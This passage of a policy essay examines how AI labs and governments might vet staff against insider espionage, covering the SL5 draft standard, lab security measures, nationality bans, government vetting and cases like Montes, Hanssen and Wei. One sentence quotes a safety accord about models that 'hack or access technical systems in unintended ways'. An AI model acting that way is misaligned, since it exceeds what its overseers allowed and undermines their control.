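Khawam and Schnabel would scale the checks to the harm a person could do. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version and sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. It is a preliminary draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from leading labs. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, a term from the research organisation RAND for defences that could plausibly stop the most capable states.

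The table sets the two schemes side by side. Their categories do not match exactly, so the middle row is approximate.

| Staff | Just Security | Thiergart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Most employees | Immigration status and government lists | A disclosure form modelled on the government's SF-86; a recheck every 18 months at the lowest level |
| People who query unreleased models or run tests for biological, nuclear or cyber dangers | Review of substantive contacts | The same form; from level 3, a duty to report foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
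| The few who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | Questionnaire based on SEAD-4, and continuous vetting | The form, plus interviews with the person and referees; notice of travel; a recheck every 13 months at the top level |

The SL5 draft requires far more of ordinary staff. Even a recruiter or an accountant would fill in a version of the government's clearance questionnaire. Khawam and Schnabel would exempt most staff from this, which makes their scheme cheaper to run and easier to defend on privacy grounds.

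Even the tighter SL5 schedule might have missed Alfozan. He had been at OpenAI for about 15 months when the FBI arrested him, long enough to have been rechecked if he was at the top level but not if he was at the lowest.

Both schemes rank people mainly by their access to models and critical systems, so neither Alfozan nor someone with Ahmad Abouammo's job at Twitter would necessarily have ranked high. A lab could fix this by ranking people higher if they deal with foreign officials or work near executives.

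Thiergart and colleagues describe their levels as the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but they call private vetting "inherently limited" and list whether labs need government help as an open question. They are also unsure how to screen staff in other countries to the same standard, and whether California's privacy laws allow the monitoring they want. Another top-level requirement, restrictions on what staff do after leaving, would conflict with California's long-standing refusal to enforce most non-compete agreements.

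### What the labs do now

No lab has published a full account of how it vets people. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Constantin reports that the company has also recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security.

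Most counterintelligence jobs at AI companies pay $200,000 to $500,000, according to data cited by Ma, and a former Secret Service agent said that demand for people with relevant experience exceeds supply. Anthropic's 33 hires in 2026 compare with nine in all of 2024. These figures show how worried the companies are, but not whether the new staff have caught anyone.

Labs are also restricting access within their offices. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off some areas, and keeps visitor meeting rooms separate from private ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other Meta employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

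The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's security briefings use old Russian attempts to seduce American diplomats as examples. It also says that staff at the leading labs must use privacy screens on public transport and wipe whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them. Twitter's media team had no warning that anyone might approach them, so even basic training is an improvement.

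Much of this is recent. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some OpenAI staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Several former employees were not surprised when the company found the recorder. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading labs were only just reaching Level 3 of RAND's five security levels, the one meant to cope with insiders. The estimate may be out of date, since the labs have added many security staff this year.

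### Protection that needs no suspect

Some controls work without anyone guessing who might be a spy, and the simplest is requiring two people to approve an action. The Korea Daily reports that Anthropic requires more than one employee to approve access to its core datasets. Under the SL5 draft, only people at the top level could enter the most secure areas unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times. A state would then need two recruits in the right jobs, or one recruit and an inattentive colleague. That is harder but possible, since the Saudis cultivated two people at Twitter.

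A lab can also make weights physically slow to steal. The SL5 draft would keep them in isolated computer systems and limit how much data can leave. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the only connection out carries one megabyte a second. Copying the weights would take about 23 days even if the thief used the whole connection, giving the lab that long to notice. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled on a speed limit, and one low enough to stop a thief could also hinder training a model across several sites.

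A lab can also search rooms for listening devices without having a suspect. *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* (Cross, 2026) reports that a security team found the OpenAI recorder during a routine sweep. If so, a procedure that treated every employee alike caught what a hiring check would probably have missed. The timing also helped, since the sweep came about two days after the device was installed.

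Monitoring software is less reliable. The Korea Daily reports that Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious activity and document access by employees. Facade was therefore in use when Ding copied more than a thousand files, yet he continued for about a year. Such software also flags innocent people, but they can at least explain a strange download because it is something they did.

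All these controls protect weights better than ideas. RAND points out that weights can be stored in one secure place, while research insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Labs can limit how many projects each person learns about, but researchers who can't talk to one another make slower progress.

### Should labs exclude foreign staff?

Some officials would rather screen people by nationality. According to a report in The Information, cited by Just Security, Trump administration officials had floated barring foreign employees at American labs from the most advanced models. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality,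 so it shut off access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Congress had debated a similar question about government laboratories at a 2025 hearing titled *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*.

The best argument for excluding foreign citizens is that a background check can find only ties that already exist. Lyons says that under a 2017 intelligence law, Chinese citizens face imprisonment if they refuse to cooperate with their government. A researcher who is loyal to the lab today could be pressured tomorrow through threats to their parents, and no questionnaire can predict that. Someone who accepts this argument might exclude foreign citizens only from the few jobs with direct access to weights, which would harm the lab much less than a general ban.

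Citizenship is a poor measure of that danger, though. A naturalised American with parents in Beijing is as exposed as a Chinese citizen with parents there, and more exposed than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California. A citizens-only rule would also have let in Abouammo and Charles Lieber, an American-born Harvard chemist whom a jury convicted in 2021 of lying about his part in a Chinese talent programme. Lyons wants tougher checks but does not propose exclusion, and he calls the ability to attract foreign talent, including Chinese talent, one of America's most decisive advantages.

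The labs could hardly do without these researchers. Khawam and Schnabel cite a count in which 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. They also note that China is the main alternative destination for these researchers. A ban meant to stop a few of them from taking secrets to China could lead many of them to move there and take their knowledge with them.

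Khawam and Schnabel would judge people by their contacts and conduct. This is fairer, but some unfairness remains because people born in China will have most of the contacts with China. A lab can reduce this by giving little weight to ordinary family ties and more to undisclosed payments, concealed jobs and dealings with officials, which are also better evidence.

The Justice Department's China Initiative, launched in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, shows the risk of giving too much weight to the ties themselves. It included real spying cases, such as that of Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer who targeted GE Aviation. But many of the cases against academics concerned missing disclosures on grant forms and did not allege spying. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that almost 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted,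 though many cases were still open.

Failed prosecutions for allegedly hiding ties to China have harmed two professors. Police arrested Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2020 for allegedly concealing a post in Beijing, and the university fired him. His trial ended without a verdict, a judge then acquitted him, and the university rehired him. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen of MIT in January 2021 with hiding Chinese ties from the Energy Department. They dropped the case a year later after learning that the department had not required him to disclose those ties.

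The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no bias in its prosecutors' decisions but that the programme had created a harmful perception of unequal treatment. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, taken around that time, 61 percent said they had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer. Still, some of the scientists surveyed work in fields that AI labs want to hire from.

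## Would government vetting of AI lab staff close the gap?

Government vetting would narrow the gap but not close it. An agency could warn a lab about an employee who already appears in its intelligence files, which no private check can do, but it would usually have nothing on an agent it had not noticed. Cuba, Russia and China have all had agents among people the US government had vetted for access to its secrets. In June 2026 the White House offered AI companies help with vetting. Six months later, no agency appears to have announced that it is providing this help.

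### The offer to AI companies

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is a directive on military and intelligence uses of AI. It gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies that build the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, staging mock attacks on AI systems and "assisting with personnel vetting". The deadline passed on 3 October, but the agencies could have met it without vetting anybody because that part is optional.

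It is also unclear which agency would do the work. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, assigns the partnerships to the NSA's AI Security Center. That centre belongs to a part of the NSA that helps defence contractors protect their networks, so it knows far more about hackers than about background investigations. DCSA, the Pentagon's vetting agency, could take over the investigations. The guide's passage on partnerships does not mention the FBI, although the FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States.

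AI labs have people who would know whom to contact in government. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, and Anthropic appointed Dave Luber, the NSA's former cybersecurity director, to an advisory council, Ma reports. But government agencies may have limited capacity to help. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that the agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One.

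President Trump signed two more documents about AI on 29 September, the day before OpenAI staff found the recorder in their conference room, but neither adds anything on vetting. One is an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The other is a voluntary accord with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside evaluator and put a board committee in charge of all three. The wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* covers models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", but not people who do the same.

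The accord leaves room for later laws, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves.

Even labs that are not worried about spies have a reason to want the government's help. The export-control order on Anthropic's models in June cut off the company's foreign staff overnight, and Just Security warns that the government could do the same with any lab's next model. A lab whose foreign researchers had already passed a federal check could argue more strongly for keeping them at work.

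### One researcher and an unexplained "no"

Just Security suggests that the government keep its intelligence and give the lab only a recommendation about the employee's access. This would protect the agency's sources, and the lab would never hold a sensitive report that California law might require it to share.

The Commerce Department already assesses individual employees of private companies in a similar way. To let a foreign employee work with certain controlled technology, a company must apply for a licence for that person and attach a résumé. Officials assess the risk that the person would pass the technology on and can approve the application with conditions.

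Suppose a lab wants to move a researcher onto the small team that can copy model weights. She was born in Shanghai, holds a green card and has worked at the lab for four years. The lab asks her to consent to a government check. She can refuse, but if refusing costs her the move, her consent is not fully voluntary. If she agrees, she will probably fill in a federal questionnaire, and lying on it could be a crime.

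Suppose an American agency is vetting a woman for access at an AI lab and finds her number on a contact list it obtained from an intelligence officer in Shanghai. The officer may have recruited her, or he may have posed as the organiser of a conference she once thought of attending, which she could explain in a minute. But asking her about him would reveal that the agency has his contacts, and if she is his agent, she will tell him. The agency therefore asks her nothing and recommends against giving her access.

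A 1995 executive order entitles people refused a security clearance to a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits, and to a chance to reply and appeal. Courts rarely review the merits of a refusal, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that such decisions belong to the executive branch. The researcher would have less protection, because she has not applied for a clearance and, under a standard clause, NSPM-11 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

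US government vetting of private companies' staff has been challenged in court before. In 1953 the Navy barred William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and senior manager at a private contractor, from secret work, relying partly on statements by informants he never got to question. The company had no use for him without access, and he ended up as a draftsman on much lower pay. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised a system that could take away someone's job without letting them question the informants. President Eisenhower responded with an order that gave contractors' employees hearings, with exceptions for secret sources.

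A lab could lawfully ignore a government recommendation to exclude a researcher, unlike an order. But few executives would want to explain that decision after a theft, so most would probably treat every "no" as final. The lab would then bear the legal risk, because a voluntary recommendation may not count as the kind of government security requirement that excuses an employer from a claim of national-origin discrimination. If the researcher sued, the lab would have to defend its decision without knowing the reason for the recommendation.

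How strongly a "no" suggests that someone is an agent depends on the reason for it. In the earlier example of a lab with 5,000 staff and five agents, specific intelligence leads named about four people, and 38 percent of those leads were right. Suppose the agency also says no to 1 percent of the other staff because it cannot verify their years abroad. That adds about 50 people, nearly all of them innocent. The lab then has about 54 refusals that it cannot tell apart, and fewer than 3 percent of them concern an agent.

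The agency could avoid most of this confusion by giving a separate answer, "could not complete", when it lacks information. But a spy who received a plain "no" would then know that the agency had incriminating information about them. A foreign service could send several applicants and learn from the answers which of them the Americans had discovered.

Government approval can also mislead a lab. If the FBI were investigating the researcher, it might not want her to know. A refusal could end the investigation, but an approval would give a suspected spy access to the weights. Just Security does not resolve this problem. A lab that joins such a scheme should first get a promise that the government will never approve anyone it is actively investigating, even if that sometimes means long, unexplained delays.

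If the agency rejects the researcher without explanation, the fairest response is probably for the lab to leave her in her current job at the same pay, keep her away from the weights, and not tell other employers. This limits the harm to her if the agency is wrong and protects the weights if it is right, though it doesn't protect the lab's ideas.

### Japan, Britain and the Netherlands

Other countries already vet private workers and have had to settle some of these questions in law.

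| System | Private workers covered | What the employer learns | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, economic-security clearances | Staff of companies that receive designated information from the government | Whether the person passed | The person can complain to the agency that decided; the employer may not use the result for other purposes |
| Britain, civil nuclear vetting | Employees and contractors with access to nuclear sites, materials or sensitive information | Whether the person has clearance | Existing staff can appeal; job applicants have fewer rights |
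| Netherlands, positions of trust | Anyone in a job that a minister has designated, including many at airports and defence companies | Whether the person has a certificate of no objection | The person can object and then go to court |

Japan's law took effect in May 2025 and extends clearances to people who handle government information about critical infrastructure and supply chains. If the worker consents, the Cabinet Office checks criminal history, finances, drinking, mental health, and the nationality of close relatives. An approval can last ten years. Employers learn the outcome but may not demote or dismiss someone for failing or refusing the check. This comes close to the recommendation-only design, with a protection for workers that the American proposal lacks.

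But the Japanese law covers secrets that belong to the government, so a Tokyo AI company could not use it to vet the people who handle its own model weights. The scheme is also too new to judge by its results, though an older Japanese law on state secrets, which covers mostly officials, offers a hint of what to expect. In roughly that law's first year, the government assessed about 97,000 people and failed one. Perhaps the rest were all reliable, but a very weak test would also produce a failure rate that low.

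British nuclear workers, unlike their American counterparts, are checked against the records of a domestic intelligence service, MI5. Even the lowest level of national security vetting includes this check. Higher levels add a credit check and, for the most sensitive jobs, long interviews about money, relationships and foreign contacts. The employer never sees the MI5 file. A state can therefore routinely check the staff of private companies against its counterintelligence records, at least in an industry it already regulates closely.

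In the Netherlands, the intelligence service AIVD does the vetting itself, so the people who decide also hold the files. It can refuse applicants based on evidence they aren't allowed to see. If the applicant agrees, though, a judge can read the secret evidence and decide whether it supports the refusal. The Shanghai researcher still wouldn't be able to explain the phone number, but an independent judge would at least consider whether it was enough to justify a refusal.

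The AIVD publishes how many people it investigates and how many it refuses, but not how many of those refused were working for a foreign state. Neither Japan nor Britain appears to publish that number either. Many refusals concern criminal records, which a private employer could often have found without help. The foreign schemes therefore show that government vetting of private staff is workable and can be reasonably fair, but they provide little evidence that it stops spies.

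### Three spies who passed

The best public evidence comes from spies who passed the American government's vetting. It is skewed in the same way as the court files, because few applicants rejected in vetting become as well known as Glenn Shriver.

Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) hired her in 1985, and the background investigation did not reveal it. In 1994 she passed a polygraph, for which the Cubans had trained her. In 1996 a colleague reported his suspicions about her to Scott Carmichael, a DIA security officer, who interviewed her and closed the matter.

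Intelligence about Cuba exposed Montes. American officials learned that Cuba had an agent in Washington. They had a few details about the person but no name. In 2000 Carmichael heard about the search for the agent and compared the details with the DIA's staff records. One detail was a 1996 trip to the US base at Guantánamo Bay, and Montes had been there at the right time. The FBI arrested her in September 2001.

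The Montes case supports government help for labs, but it counts against a system in which the government only sends back recommendations. Investigators had a good lead but could not connect it to anyone until her employer searched its records. At a lab, the equivalent records would be badge logs, travel bookings and file-access logs. An agency with a similar lead would have to tell someone at the lab what to look for.

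Robert Hanssen had been an FBI agent for about three years when he first sold secrets to Soviet military intelligence in 1979, so no hiring check could have caught him. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2003 that the bureau never gave him a polygraph in his 25-year career and that its later background checks on him were poor. His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, raised concerns in 1990 after hearing about unexplained cash in Hanssen's home, but the bureau did not follow up. Hanssen also searched the FBI's case database for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him, and nobody noticed the searches.

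While Hanssen was still spying, the FBI became convinced that the spy was Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who was in fact innocent. Investigators still believed Kelley was guilty after he passed a polygraph, and the CIA suspended him for well over a year. The FBI identified Hanssen only after it bought the file from a Russian source. A lab that receives an unexplained "no" should remember that the person may be innocent, since professional counterintelligence officers were sure of Kelley's guilt with far more evidence than a phone number.

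One could object that both cases are old and that vetting has improved. The Pentagon, for example, used to rely on reinvestigating cleared staff every five or ten years, but in October 2021 it announced that it had enrolled all of them in continuous vetting.

Jinchao Wei, a sailor with a security clearance on the assault ship USS *Essex*, began spying four months after that announcement. In February 2022 a Chinese intelligence officer contacted him on social media, posing as a naval enthusiast. Wei told another sailor that the approach looked like espionage, but went ahead. Over about 18 months he sent photographs, ship locations and dozens of technical manuals, and received more than $12,000. A jury convicted him in August 2025, and in January 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than 16 years in prison.

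Nobody has explained publicly how investigators found Wei, so continuous vetting may have played some part, though that seems unlikely. Payments averaging less than $700 a month would hardly stand out in a bank account, and he had no arrest to trigger an alert. His conversation with the other sailor was a much clearer sign, but it wasn't in any database.

Continuous vetting is better suited to catching a spy who falls into debt or gets arrested. An AI researcher with a high salary and a friendly contact abroad is more like Wei.

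### Years spent abroad

Government investigators can check an American's life in Ohio quite thoroughly by visiting old neighbours, calling former managers and requesting court files. They can't do this in China, where the authorities would not cooperate and a former classmate who spoke frankly to an American investigator could get into serious trouble. Allied services can help with the years a researcher spent in London or Toronto, but probably not with a childhood in Wuhan or a first degree in Tehran.

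The United States mostly avoids the problem by granting clearances only to citizens. Britain normally expects applicants to have lived in the country for three years for the lowest level of clearance, five for the middle one and ten for the highest. The Dutch can refuse a certificate because they have too little information to judge, even if nothing suggests that the person is disloyal. These rules make sense for governments, which can recruit mainly from their own citizens. A lab that applied them would have to keep many of its newest foreign researchers away from sensitive work.

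The US Army tried deeper vetting of skilled immigrants in the programme through which Ji Chaoqun had enlisted. In 2016 the Pentagon stopped taking new recruits into the programme and ordered extra counterintelligence checks on those who had already signed up. Thousands of people, many with medical or language skills that the military badly needed, waited months or years for an answer, and some lost their legal right to stay in the country while they waited. Ji's case shows that the worry was legitimate. But the Army could wait much longer than a lab could, and it had far more power over its recruits than a lab would have over a researcher with other job offers.

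Even ordinary clearances are slow. In 2024 and 2025, a typical top-secret case took about eight months, not counting the slowest tenth of cases. If a lab hired 100 people a year for its most sensitive jobs and each had to wait that long to start, it would lose about 67 person-years of work annually. Just Security notes that export licensing has the same defect, because companies must keep employees away from controlled work while their applications are pending. Letting people start on an interim approval would avoid the delay, but a spy with access to model weights may need only a few weeks to steal them.

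A quicker alternative would be a name check, in which the agency compares a list of staff with its existing files. With dates of birth and passport numbers to separate people who share a name, this could take days. It would miss agents whom the government had never noticed, but a full investigation often misses them too. The lead that exposed Montes arrived long after a check of her application would have ended, so the agency could also keep the list and call the lab if a new source or a captured phone produced a match.

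Such a list would give an intelligence agency a permanent record of everyone who works on the most advanced AI, including thousands of people suspected of nothing, and a foreign service would have a strong motive to steal it. Limiting the list to the few dozen or few hundred staff who can access raw weights would reduce both risks, but it would also leave out people like Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of planting the recorder.
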